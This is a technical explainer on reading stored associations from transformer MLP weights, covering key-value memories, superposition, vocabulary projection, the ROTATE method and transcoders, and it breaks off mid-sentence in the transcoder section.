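# Reading stored associations from model weights instead of activations

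## What does it mean to read an association from a network's weights?

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Nearly all current models are transformers, which consist of a stack of blocks, each with an attention layer and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer. The attention layer moves information between token positions, and the MLP layer processes each position separately. MLP layers store associations, meaning that a certain pattern in a layer's input produces a particular change in its output. For example, a layer might raise the probability of "Paris" in response to the name of the Eiffel Tower.

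These associations are stored in the layer's weights, which are numbers set during training and fixed afterwards. When the model runs on a text, it computes other numbers, called activations, which differ from one input to the next. Much of the research on how language models work starts by running the model on a large body of text and looking for regularities in its activations. Reading associations from weights means skipping as much of that step as possible and working out from the weights which inputs the layer maps to which outputs. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) describes the goal as reading a network the way people read a computer program.

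### What an MLP layer computes

At every token position a transformer carries a vector of $d$ numbers, the residual stream. Each layer reads this vector and adds its own output to it:

$$h' = h + \text{Attn}(h), \qquad h'' = h' + \text{MLP}(h')$$

The attention layer also looks at the vectors of other positions. Since layers only add to the stream, its value at any depth is the sum of the token's initial vector and everything that earlier layers wrote. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, treat the stream as a communication channel that connects all layers but does no processing itself. The formulas leave out a normalisation step that rescales the stream before each layer reads it. Most of that step can be folded into the neighbouring weights, but one scale factor depends on the input and so can't be read from the weights alone.

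The plain form of the MLP layer has two weight matrices with a nonlinearity $\sigma$ between them:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2$$

The first matrix takes the $d$ numbers up to a larger number $m$, often four times $d$. The nonlinearity then acts on each of the $m$ numbers separately. The simplest choice is the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones alone. Each of the $m$ positions in the middle is a neuron. Neuron $i$ owns one row of $W_1$, written $k_i$, and one column of $W_2$, written $v_i$, and the layer is a sum over neurons:

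$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \sigma(k_i \cdot x + b_i)\, v_i + b_2$$

Many recent models, Llama 3 among them, use a gated form with three matrices. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, write it as

$$\text{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{out}}\big(\sigma(W_{\text{gate}}\,x) \odot (W_{\text{in}}\,x)\big)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. A gated neuron has two vectors that read from the stream and one that writes to it, and its activation is the product of the two readings. With the gate open, the neuron adds its output vector when the other reading is positive and subtracts it when that reading is negative. One neuron can therefore push the output in two opposite directions, depending on the input.

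### Neurons as keys and values

The sum over neurons resembles a lookup table. Each neuron's input weights $k_i$ act as a key, the pattern that an input has to match, and its output weights $v_i$ act as a value, which the layer returns when the match is good. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) traces this idea to the transformer's inventors, who pointed it out in 2017. It became the usual way to think about MLP layers after *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) examined what the entries contained.

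Their model had 16 layers of 4,096 neurons each and was trained on Wikipedia text. They sampled 160 keys. For each key, they ran the training text through the model, collected the 25 passages that activated its neuron most, and asked graduate students in language processing to find what the passages had in common. The students found at least one pattern for every key. A neuron in the first layer responded to text ending in the word "substitutes", and one in the last layer responded to text about television shows.

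Geva and colleagues did use weights to read the values. They multiplied each $v_i$ by the model's output embedding matrix, which gives one score per token in the vocabulary, and took the highest-scoring token. Then they checked whether it matched the next token in the passage that most activated the corresponding key. It almost never did in layers 1 to 10. From layer 11 on, the match rate rose to 3.5%, which is low but well above the 0.0004% expected from random guessing. So in the study that established MLP layers as memories, they read only the value half of each memory from the weights and interpreted the keys by running text through the model.

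The paper also gave reasons to doubt that each neuron corresponds to one association. The students found an average of 3.6 patterns per key. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's neurons, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top token was not the top token of any single neuron, so the layer's output combined many entries.

### Recording a layer and reading it

A record of activations shows only how a network responded to the inputs that were tried. If the 25 passages that activate a neuron most strongly are all about television, the neuron responds to television in that sample of text, but it may also respond to a rare chemical name that the sample lacks. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, that behavioural tests can confirm that a capability is present but cannot verify that it is absent. The same reasoning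 applies to a finite record of activations. Avrahamy and colleagues add that the choice of text can bias the results and that running the model over enough text can take a lot of computation.

An input-independent readout uses a network's fixed weights to describe which inputs a layer maps to which outputs. It is useful because the weights are the same for every input, so a correct description would hold even for inputs that nobody thought to try, including a trigger phrase that no tester would type.

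How independent a method is of activations depends on where it uses data, and people mean at least three different things when they say they don't need activations.

In the strictest sense, reading an association from a network's weights means finding it without using any input text at any stage. Multiplying a neuron's output weights by the output embedding matrix meets this definition. So does Avrahamy and colleagues' search, which rotates a neuron's weight vector until it lines up with a narrow set of tokens.

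In a looser sense, researchers can use text to train a tool, then read only the tool's weights. Transcoders, wide layers that learn to imitate an MLP, work this way. The final description consists of fixed numbers, but the training text influences which patterns the tool learns to detect, and a pattern absent from that text is unlikely to get its own unit. Turner and colleagues trained their transcoder on about 1.6 billion activation samples from a model with only 2.9 million parameters.

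In the third meaning, researchers derive the description from weights, then run text through the model to check it, filter it or put it into words. Turner and colleagues multiplied out the connections between their transcoder's units, then used some 537 million tokens to estimate which connections had any effect on the model's predictions. The method used by Avrahamy's group also fits this meaning. Their search uses no text, but a language model then describes each direction the search finds, partly from passages in a sample of 2 million tokens.

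Only the data-free version fully covers untried inputs. However, it also offers the least help in deciding what the entries are, which has to be done before any of them can be read.

### Features, superposition and virtual weights

If neurons mix several patterns, the usual candidates for the table's entries are features instead. A feature is a direction in the model's vectors, or a unit in some replacement for part of the model, that researchers take to stand for one concept. Researchers often find features with a sparse autoencoder, a wide network that learns to rebuild a model's activations by adding up a few directions from a long learned list.

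The leading explanation for mixed neurons is superposition, the storage of more features than there are dimensions. A space of $d$ dimensions can hold only $d$ directions at right angles to each other, but far more that are nearly at right angles. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained very small networks on artificial data and showed that they store extra features in these nearly perpendicular directions when each feature is rarely active. Because the directions overlap, one active feature looks like faint activity in several others, and the network needs a nonlinearity such as the ReLU to filter out this interference. Superposition would also help large models, since halfway up a 50-layer transformer, the layers below have about 100 times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions to carry their output. For large language models superposition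 is still a hypothesis, and Barez and colleagues cite work in which mixed neurons appeared even though there were enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

To connect features through weights, one multiplies. Suppose feature $i$ writes along direction $a_i$, feature $j$ reads along direction $b_j$, and the matrix $W$ lies between them. Then

$$b_j^\top W a_i$$

is a single fixed number: the amount that one unit of feature $i$ adds to the input of feature $j$ along that path. It is the virtual weight between them. No such number exists anywhere in the model's memory, hence "virtual". Elhage, Nanda and colleagues introduced the term for whole layers, multiplying the output weights of one by the input weights of a later one. A table of virtual weights between features is the most direct form that a readout of associations could take.

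### Three keys in two dimensions

A small case shows what such a table contains. Take a space of two dimensions and three features whose directions are 120 degrees apart:

$$k_1 = (1,\,0), \qquad k_2 = \left(-\tfrac12,\, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \qquad k_3 = \left(-\tfrac12,\, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

Each direction has a dot product of 1 with itself and $-\tfrac12$ with each of the other two. According to the toy-model work of Elhage, Hume and colleagues, this triangle is the best layout for three equally important and equally rare features in two dimensions.

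Now store three associations: 1 leads to 2, 2 leads to 3, and 3 leads to 1. The same three directions serve as keys and as values. The simplest recipe, which goes back to Teuvo Kohonen's work in 1972, adds up one outer product of value and key for each association:

$$W = k_2 k_1^\top + k_3 k_2^\top + k_1 k_3^\top$$

The virtual weight from feature 1 to feature 2 has one contribution from each stored pair:

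$$k_2^\top W k_1 = (1)(1) + \left(-\tfrac12\right)\left(-\tfrac12\right) + \left(-\tfrac12\right)\left(-\tfrac12\right) = 1.5$$

From feature 1 to feature 3, which nobody associated, the same sum gives $-\tfrac12 - \tfrac12 + \tfrac14 = -0.75$. The full table is:

| From | To 1 | To 2 | To 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.75 | **1.5** | −0.75 |
| 2 | −0.75 | −0.75 | **1.5** |
| 3 | **1.5** | −0.75 | −0.75 |

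With key 1 active alone, the three outputs receive −0.75, 1.5 and −0.75. A ReLU on the outputs sets the negative ones to zero and leaves only feature 2, so the lookup works. But someone who read the table without knowing how it was made would report nine connections, six of them inhibitory. Those six arise because three directions are squeezed into two dimensions. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) makes the general point that once features are in superposition, the weights between them are in superposition too.

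The six also affect the output. When keys 1 and 2 are both active at full strength, features 2 and 3 each receive 0.75, half of what they would receive if the keys were activated separately. If key 2 is half as strong as key 1 or weaker, feature 3 receives nothing, so the association from 2 to 3 disappears for that input. When all three keys are equally active, their contributions cancel and the output is zero.

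The three key directions also can't be determined from $W$ alone. $W$ is a rotation by 120 degrees combined with a stretch by 1.5, and storing the same three associations with the triangle of keys turned to any other angle produces the same four numbers. The features therefore have to come from somewhere else before anyone can compute the table. A real MLP is less ambiguous because its nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, which distinguishes the neurons' own directions from others. However, features in superposition needn't line up with those directions.

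At realistic sizes, the stray entries far outnumber the real ones. *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* (Barnfield, Kim and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for $n$ random key-value pairs in $d$ dimensions, some matrix of this kind can return the right value for every key if $d^2$ is above roughly $2n\log n$, and none can if it is below. A matrix with a thousand rows and columns can therefore hold tens of thousands of pairs. Kohonen's plain sum needs $d^2$ to be about four times as large. In that sum, each true pair scores about 1, while the false pairs' scores average about zero, with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{n}/d$. For $d = 1{,}000$ and $n = 10{,}000$, the standard deviation is 0.1, and the memory should retrieve every pair. But there are nearly 100 million false pairs. Their scores approximately follow a bell curve, so about 135,000 of them land above 0.3,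 compared with 10,000 true pairs. A higher cut-off would separate the two groups fairly well here, but it may not in a trained model, where associations differ in strength.

A nonlinear MLP can store a number of associations nearly proportional to its parameter count, according to *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (2024). A wide layer in a large model has hundreds of millions of parameters, so a list of the associations it could store would be very long.

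### What a complete readout would contain

A complete readout of an MLP layer would list every association the layer stores and no others, and give the conditions under which each applies. For the three-key matrix, the readout would have three lines, each with a note on what happens when other keys are active.

Completeness is hard to establish because there is no independent list of the associations a trained model has stored. Even a complete readout of one layer may miss the facts, because they may be stored elsewhere. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, trained one-layer transformers on made-up facts about made-up subjects and found that the facts were stored in the subjects' embeddings, the vectors that represent them at the input. The MLP had learned to pick out the part of a subject's vector that matched a given relation, such as "birthplace".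 When the researchers froze the MLP and supplied suitable embeddings for a new set of facts, it answered correctly without retraining. A perfect readout of that MLP would therefore show how it selects a birthplace but would not contain any birthplaces. Their main experiments used small models and synthetic data, so it is unclear how far large models work this way, but the result challenges the assumption that an MLP that helps recall a fact must contain it.

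To exclude spurious entries, a reader has to tell the 1.5s from the −0.75s without knowing in advance which associations training stored. Size separates them in the three-key table, but it is a poor guide in trained models, where some large virtual weights are also interference.

Whether an association takes effect depends on the neuron's threshold, on the second reading in a gated layer, and on whatever else is active at the time. These conditions are easy to forget because a table of virtual weights doesn't show them. Turner and colleagues describe a transcoder feature that responds strongly only to line breaks in blocks of repetitive computer code. Its direct weight from the line-break token is weakly positive, like its weights from many other tokens, and its strongest negative weights come from other whitespace tokens. When the surrounding text is code, the attention layer pushes the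 feature to activate on line breaks and other whitespace alike, and the negative weights cancel that push for everything except the line break. They worked this out partly from activations recorded on text.

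## What can be read from the MLP's own neurons without any data?

Neurons are the obvious units to start with because nobody has to train a tool to find them. The weights also specify exactly which directions a neuron reads from and writes to, but each direction is an unlabeled list of a few thousand numbers. Vocabulary projection labels these directions by comparing them with the model's token vectors.

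### Projecting a neuron onto the vocabulary

The output side is the simpler one. At the end of a transformer, the unembedding matrix $U$ holds one vector $u_t$ for each token $t$, and the token's score is the dot product of $u_t$ with the residual stream. Exponentiating the scores and rescaling them to sum to one gives the next-token probabilities. Suppose a neuron with output vector $v$ and activation $a$ adds $a\,v$ to the stream, and no later layer responds to it. The score of token $t$ then changes by $a\,(u_t \cdot v)$, and before rescaling its probability changes by a factor of

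$$\exp\big(a\,(u_t \cdot v)\big)$$

*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, 2022) splits the exponent into the activation $a$, which depends on the input, and $u_t \cdot v$, which does not. Sorting all tokens by $u_t \cdot v$, from highest to lowest, ranks the whole vocabulary. When $a$ is positive, the neuron promotes the tokens at the top of the ranking and suppresses those at the bottom.

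To test whether such rankings mean anything, graduate students examined 280 output vectors, ten randomly chosen from each layer of a model trained on Wikipedia and of a small GPT-2. They looked for patterns shared by at least four of each vector's top 30 tokens. One GPT-2 vector had "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda" near the top, and another had "kg", "yards" and "pounds". In the Wikipedia model, 55.1% of the top tokens fitted some pattern, compared with 22.7% for random vectors. In GPT-2 the figures were 37% and 16%. The lists are clearly informative, but the students found no pattern for nearly two-thirds of GPT-2's top tokens.

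*Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (Dar, Geva and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to input vectors. A neuron with input vector $k$ responds to the dot product $k \cdot x$, where $x$ is the layer's input. If $x$ is roughly a sum of token embeddings, then a token $t$ with embedding $e_t$ adds about $k \cdot e_t$ to that product. Sorting tokens by $k \cdot e_t$ gives a list of the tokens that the neuron detects.

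A matrix that inverts the embedding translates $k$ into vocabulary space more exactly than plain products with the embeddings do. It preserves every dot product, but only if one keeps the scores of all 50,000 tokens, which are too many to read. When Dar and colleagues kept only the 1,000 largest scores, the inverse matrix preserved dot products poorly (0.10 on a scale where 1 is perfect), while the plain products preserved them well (0.83).

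### Why some layers are easier to read

The output calculation assumed that no later layer responds to what the neuron wrote. That holds in the last layer but not in the first, where the neuron's output still has to pass through the rest of the model. Cui, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DV-Lens*, make the missing step explicit. A small change in the neuron's activation changes the token scores in proportion to

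$$U J v$$

where $J$ is the Jacobian of the later layers, the matrix that gives the change in each number at the end for a small change in each number at the neuron's layer. Plain vocabulary projection replaces $J$ with the identity matrix and so ignores every later layer. Since $J$ differs from text to text, Cui and colleagues average it over a set of prompts, which means their readout is no longer data-free.

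Even with this correction, early layers are hard to read. In tests on nine models, slightly increasing individual activations changed token scores in the predicted direction 98% of the time. However, in the earliest layers sampled, only 21.4% of the 64 tokens predicted to change most (32 up, 32 down) were among those that changed most, compared with 67.2% in the latest layers. These figures average over attention and MLP weights.

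A list from an early layer can still be coherent, since Geva and colleagues found recognisable concepts in every layer they examined. But such a list is less informative about the model's final output.

The input side has a similar problem, because the matrix that best matches the residual stream depends on the layer. In the first layers the stream is still close to the embeddings of the input tokens, while in late layers it is closer to the unembedding vectors of likely next tokens. GPT-2 and Gemma 2 use the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so there is no choice to make. Llama 3.1 8B has separate matrices, and Avrahamy and colleagues ran their main tests on its 18th and 22nd layers, where the stream is better aligned with the unembedding matrix.

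Some neurons have no meaningful token list, whatever layer they are in. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, found many late neurons with clean lists, including one that lowers the probability of every year between 1700 and 2050, but they also found neurons that act through the final normalisation step. Such a neuron can write a large vector that favours no particular token. The normalisation then shrinks the whole residual stream, which narrows the gaps between token scores and makes the model less certain. Projecting the neuron's output vector onto the vocabulary would not reveal this effect.

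### Why a neuron with several concepts gives a muddled list

Suppose a weight vector represents a single concept and gives 50 related tokens a score ten standard deviations above the average, in a vocabulary of 256,000 (the size of Gemma 2's). Those 50 tokens will fill the top of the list when tokens are ranked by score. If a vector of the same length instead combines ten such concepts equally, in perpendicular directions, each concept's tokens score only $10/\sqrt{10} \approx 3.2$ standard deviations above the average. If the other tokens' scores follow a bell curve, about 200 unrelated tokens will score at least as high by chance. The top 30 will then mix words from several concepts with unrelated words, even though the vector contains all ten concepts.

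### How ROTATE separates the concepts

Avrahamy and colleagues built ROTATE to undo this mixing, one weight vector at a time. It searches for directions near the original vector that have cleaner token lists, which they call vocabulary channels. The measure of cleanness is kurtosis, which is large when a few values lie very far from the rest:

$$\text{Kurt}(z) = \text{mean}\left[\left(\frac{z_t - \mu}{\sigma}\right)^4\right] - 3$$

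Here $z_t$ is the score of token $t$, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of all the scores. Subtracting 3 makes the kurtosis of a bell curve zero. In the example above, the single-concept vector has a kurtosis of about 1.8 and the ten-concept mixture has less than 0.1, because the fourth power gives extreme scores much more weight.

One check of whether kurtosis tracks single concepts in real models used neurons that earlier researchers had identified as each representing one concept. The median such neuron had higher kurtosis than 90% of random neurons from the same layers in Llama-2-7B, and 95% in OLMo-7B. This check is partly circular, since a clean token list is one of the signs of such a neuron. A second check followed OLMo-2-7B through training. Kurtosis started near zero, rose sharply early on and ended highest in the middle and final layers, so training creates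 this structure.

For a weight vector $w$, ROTATE looks for a channel $v$ that minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\lambda \log\big(1 + \text{Kurt}(vU)\big) + \left(1 - \frac{w \cdot v}{\|w\|\,\|v\|}\right)$$

where $vU$ is the list of token scores for $v$. The first term rewards kurtosis. Without the second, the search could wander off to any direction with a clean token list, whether or not it had anything to do with the neuron. The number $\lambda$ sets the balance. At $\lambda = 0.5$ the channels were more distinct from one another but accounted for only 63% of the original vector's length, compared with 86% at $\lambda = 0.1$.

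The search doesn't adjust $v$ directly. It adjusts another vector $h$, which defines a Householder reflection:

$$R = I - 2\,\frac{h h^\top}{\|h\|^2}, \qquad v = Rw$$

This reflects $w$ across the plane perpendicular to $h$ and leaves its length unchanged. For example, $w = (3, 4)$ and $h = (-2, 4)$ give $v = (5, 0)$. A single reflection can turn $w$ into any other vector of the same length, so a true rotation, made of two reflections, unsurprisingly worked no better.

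Repeating the search from new starting points mostly finds the same channel again. After each round, ROTATE therefore masks the tokens whose scores lie more than a set number of standard deviations from the mean, excluding them from the kurtosis calculation. The next round then has to find extreme scores on other tokens. ROTATE also masks "glitch tokens" from the start, because they rarely appeared in training and their vectors have extreme lengths that would pull the search towards them. In a trial of 20 rounds, masking raised the share of the vector's length that the channels explained from 19% to 78%. The full procedure runs for 50 rounds and takes about four hours on one GPU for a layer of Gemma-2-2B. Runs from different random starts found much the same channels, with an average cosine similarity of 0.9 between matched pairs.

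Fifty channels together reproduce the direction of the original vector $w$ with a cosine similarity above 0.95. This doesn't show that the channels are meaningful, because fifty otherwise random vectors, each with a similarity of 0.5 to $w$, would add up to a vector with a similarity of about 0.97.

### How well the channels predict behaviour

The main tests covered 100 random neurons in each of two layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-2B-it. For comparison, Avrahamy and colleagues described each neuron with the 15 sparse autoencoder features that best matched its weights.

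The faithfulness test starts from a channel's description, which a language model wrote from tokens and passages. Given another prompt, a language model writes 40 sentences that fit the description and 40 that do not. The channel passes if the neuron's average activation is significantly higher on the sentences that fit. The completeness test takes 100 passages from the 1,000 that activate the neuron most and finds the best-matching channel for each. A language model must then pick that channel's description from a set that also includes four descriptions from different neurons.

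| | Llama, layer 18 | Llama, layer 22 | Gemma, layer 4 | Gemma, layer 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness, ROTATE | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Faithfulness, better autoencoder variant | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| Faithfulness, random baseline | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| Completeness, ROTATE | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Completeness, better autoencoder variant | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.49 |
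| Completeness, chance | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

ROTATE beat the autoencoders in every comparison, but the autoencoders were built to describe the residual stream, not single neurons. In Gemma, more than half of ROTATE's channels failed the faithfulness test, even though passing requires only a difference in averages.

Simpler weight-only methods did much worse than ROTATE. Splitting the neuron's token list into successive blocks of 50 gave a faithfulness of 0.10 and a completeness of 4%, far below chance. FastICA, a standard algorithm for separating mixed signals, scored 0.25 and 0.18. The blocks went through the same description process as ROTATE's channels, including the text passages, so the passages alone can't explain ROTATE's results.

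Two further experiments removed channels from the weights. On the input side, removing the channel that best matched a passage brought the neuron's activation on that passage close to zero, while removing a different channel barely changed it. This result is partly expected whatever the channels mean, because the experimenters had assigned each passage to the channel it was most aligned with, and subtracting that direction tends to remove the largest part of the activation.

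To test the output side, they inserted a neuron's output vector into a prompt that gets the model to repeat a word, and counted which tokens came out. Removing a channel cut the frequency of its own tokens by 87% to 90%, while removing another channel from the same neuron raised it by 14% to 24% on average. They inserted the vector at the model's first layer and at several hundred times its normal size, so the experiment shows that the channel's tokens can be decoded from the vector, but not that the neuron promotes them in ordinary use.

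For 20 Gemma neurons, 97.1% of the channels' top tokens were outside the top 200 in the neuron's own list. Avrahamy and colleagues take this as evidence that ROTATE finds tokens that plain projection misses. But the median rank was 122,302 out of 256,000, close to the median of about 128,000 expected for randomly chosen tokens. The ranks alone don't show whether these tokens reflect hidden concepts or unrelated ones, so the evidence for ROTATE has to come from the behavioural tests.

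### How complete the readout is

A completeness score of 0.55 doesn't mean that ROTATE recovers 55% of what a neuron does, because guessing can raise the score. A judge who recognised the right description for 36% to 50% of the passages and guessed on the rest would score between 0.49 and 0.60. The passages also come from the strongest 0.05% of activations in a sample of 2 million tokens, and the wrong answers describe unrelated neurons, so the judge may only need to recognise the topic to pick the right description.

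The table shows favourable layers, chosen because their weights align with the vocabulary. Completeness was between 36% and 44% in the other layers that Avrahamy and colleagues tried. They acknowledge that ROTATE can only find concepts that align with tokens, so it will miss neurons that track position in the text or regulate the model's confidence.

The evidence for ROTATE depends on text, since every behavioural test ran the model. Someone who used only the weights would have the token lists but couldn't tell which half of the channels would pass those tests. Some of the lists are obvious ("ride", "riding", "rides"), while others aren't ("gl", "Gl", "GL").

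One result suggests that reading weights helps with inputs that activation records underweight. For 150 Llama neurons, a language model compared descriptions built from channels with ones built from the texts that activate each neuron most. On moderately strong activations (ranks 100 to 500), it chose the channel-based descriptions over those from the strongest purely activation-based method 63% to 69% of the time. When the competing descriptions also included plain token lists, the two approaches nearly tied on the 100 strongest activations.

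The input-side tests used only a gated neuron's gate vector and left out its second reading vector. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, compared the two vectors across 12 models and found them close to perpendicular in most neurons. The gate vector alone therefore gives only half of the condition for a neuron's activation and doesn't determine the sign of its output.

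Perpendicular vectors can still respond to the same concept. The vectors $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ each have a cosine similarity of 0.71 with $(1, 1)$. A neuron that used the first vector for both readings would activate positively on half of the plane, but one that used a different vector for each reading would do so on only a quarter. Gerstner and Schütze call this double checking and suggest that it makes detection more precise. Reading only the gate would make such a neuron look less selective than it is.

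The gate's nonlinearity also complicates this reading, because it lets small negative values through instead of cutting them off at zero. One neuron in OLMo-7B usually suppresses the word "again" but reinforces it when "again" is only weakly present. The neuron's token lists don't indicate this reversal.

### From two lists to an association

To get from token lists to associations, one can compare a neuron's input and output descriptions, most simply by looking for shared tokens. Dar and colleagues found that a neuron's input and output lists were more alike than lists from mismatched neurons, but only about 5% of neurons in GPT-2 medium had at least 15 of the top 100 tokens in common between their two lists. Shared tokens also pick out the wrong kind of neuron for many purposes. A neuron that reads "Ireland" and writes "Dublin" stores a fact, but its lists might not overlap at all.

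Gerstner and Schütze compare each neuron's input and output weight vectors directly, without translating them into tokens. In Llama-3.2-3B, a quarter of all neurons write roughly along a direction that they also read, and in layers 7 to 11 about half do. Most of these neurons strengthen the direction they read, provided the gate is open. In the last few layers, neurons more often weaken it. The input and output directions rarely match exactly, so neurons that strengthen a direction also add something new. Gerstner and Schütze suspect that models bring in related facts this way, but they had not yet tested this by removing neurons. Their method classifies every neuron in a model without using any text, but it shows only how each neuron's output relates to its input, not what either represents.

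ROTATE can supply the content. Avrahamy and colleagues examined neuron 9005 in layer 18 of Gemma. One of its gate channels and one channel of its second input vector both match "until". On the phrase "it wasn't until 1817", the gate opened and the reading on the second vector was negative, so the neuron subtracted its output vector, which promoted "wasn't", "until" and "wait". On computer code full of minus signs and comparisons, the reading on the second vector was positive, and the neuron promoted "negative", "positive" and closing brackets. These seem to be two readable associations in one neuron, but Avrahamy and colleagues used readings from actual passages to match the channels to each other. Fifty gate channels and fifty channels of the second vector can combine in 2,500 ways, and the token lists don't show which combinations occur.

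A deeper problem is that a neuron has only one output vector. Whichever input pattern activates it, the neuron writes to all of its output channels together, and only the size and sign of the output vary. Splitting the neuron's input and output into channels and joining them again therefore gives at most two bundles per neuron, one for each sign. In each bundle, any of several inputs leads to all of several outputs.

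More specific associations have to come from neurons acting together. Say one neuron responds to $x$ or $y$ and writes $p + q$, while another responds to $x$ or $z$ and writes $p - q$. When $x$ appears, both are active and the layer writes $2p$. The layer has stored an association from $x$ to $p$ alone, but neither neuron's lists contain it. Some associations are probably stored in single neurons, since many transcoder features turn out to copy a single neuron. Reading the rest requires a unit that spans several neurons.

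## How does a transcoder make an MLP's input-output map readable?

A transcoder is a wide substitute for an MLP layer. Researchers train it to reproduce the layer's output from its input, while keeping nearly all of the transcoder's units inactive on any one input. These units are called features, and a single feature can compute what several of the MLP's neurons compute together.

In the earlier example, one neuron responds to $x$ or $y$ and writes $p + q$, and another responds to $x$ or $z$ and writes $p - q$. A transcoder can reproduce their combined output with three features. One reads $x$ and writes $2p$, one reads $y$ and writes $p + q$, and one reads $z$ and writes $p - q$. When $x$ appears alone, one feature is active instead of two neurons, so the association from $x$ to $p$ now has its own feature.

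Other researchers had already suggested transcoders, but *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) was the first paper to test them thoroughly. It also showed how to read connections between layers from the transcoders' weights.

### The parts of a transcoder

A transcoder has the same form as a plain MLP. If $x$ is the layer's input after normalisation, then

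$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \text{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each feature $i$ has an encoder vector $\text{enc}_i$, which is a row of $W_{\text{enc}}$, and a decoder vector $\text{dec}_i$, which is a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$. The encoder vector determines how strongly the feature activates. The transcoder's output is the sum of all decoder vectors, each multiplied by its feature's activation $z_i$.

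A transcoder differs from an ordinary MLP in its width and training. GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons in each MLP layer, and Dunefsky and colleagues gave each of its transcoders 24,576 features. Newer transcoders are even wider. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) uses open Qwen-3 transcoders with 163,840 features per layer.

During training the language model stays frozen and only the transcoder's weights change. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) puts the amount of training text at up to billions of tokens. Dunefsky and colleagues used 60 million tokens and minimised

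$$\|\text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x)\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, which increases with each feature's activation, so the trained transcoder uses few features at a time. A larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer features active but makes the transcoder imitate the layer less accurately.

The L1 penalty also shrinks the activations of features that should be active. Two common alternatives avoid this. TopK keeps the $K$ largest activations at each token and sets the rest to zero. There is no $\lambda$ to tune, but every token gets the same number of features, however simple or complicated it is. JumpReLU gives each feature its own threshold, leaves activations above it unchanged and sets the others to zero.

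The choice of activation function affects how much we can learn from a feature's weights. With a ReLU or JumpReLU, a feature's own encoder vector, bias and threshold fully determine when it activates. With TopK, a feature can match the input well and still stay off because $K$ other features match it better, so its weights only partly determine when it activates.

### Why describing the output isn't enough

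*Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) notes that a sparse autoencoder and a transcoder share the same encoder-decoder structure and differ only in their inputs and outputs. The autoencoder reconstructs its own input. Applied to an MLP's output, it can show that the output contains, say, a "citation" feature, but not what in the MLP's input produced that feature.

One could train an autoencoder on each side of the MLP and try to connect the two sets of features. Suppose an input feature writes along $a$ and an output feature reads along $b$. A small increase in the input feature changes the output feature in proportion to

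$$b^\top J(x)\, a$$

where $J(x)$ is the MLP's Jacobian. It depends on which neurons are active and how strongly, so the connection has a different strength for every input. Dunefsky and colleagues give the example of a feature for Polish surnames. An experiment on one prompt may show that it activates some feature after the MLP. That doesn't establish whether English surnames would do the same, or whether Polish surnames would do it in another sentence. Averaging over many prompts only describes those prompts.

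Transcoders, which are trained on the mapping, also seem to find better units than autoencoders do. Nobody knows the right units in an ordinary model, so in *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a small language model on children's stories and used its neurons as the reference. Each MLP layer had 8,192 neurons, of which only eight could be active at each token. They trained an autoencoder and a transcoder on the middle layer, each with as many features as the layer had neurons, and compared each neuron's output vector with the closest decoder vector. The average cosine similarity was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the autoencoder. The transcoder's reconstruction error was also lower, at 0.010 against 0.038.

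Korznikov and colleagues suggest that the autoencoder did worse because it received the same vector it had to rebuild, so it could use convenient directions that the MLP doesn't use, while the transcoder's directions also had to fit the input. The transcoder still did better when they changed the number of active features to 4 or 16. However, a similarity of 0.709 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees, even though this layer was built from exactly the kind of units that a transcoder is designed to find.

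### Splitting a connection into two factors

With transcoders in two layers, one can work out how a feature $i$ in the earlier layer affects a feature $j$ in the later one. The later feature's activation is

$$z_j = \text{ReLU}(\text{enc}_j \cdot x' + b_j)$$

where $x'$ is the residual stream at the later layer. Leaving normalisation aside, $x'$ is the sum of everything that earlier layers wrote, so $\text{enc}_j \cdot x'$ splits into one term per earlier layer. The term for the earlier MLP, with input $x$, is $\text{enc}_j \cdot \text{MLP}(x)$. Putting the transcoder in the MLP's place gives

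$$\text{enc}_j \cdot \text{MLP}(x) \approx \sum_i z_i\,(\text{dec}_i \cdot \text{enc}_j) + \text{constant}$$

where the constant comes from the decoder's bias. Feature $i$ therefore contributes

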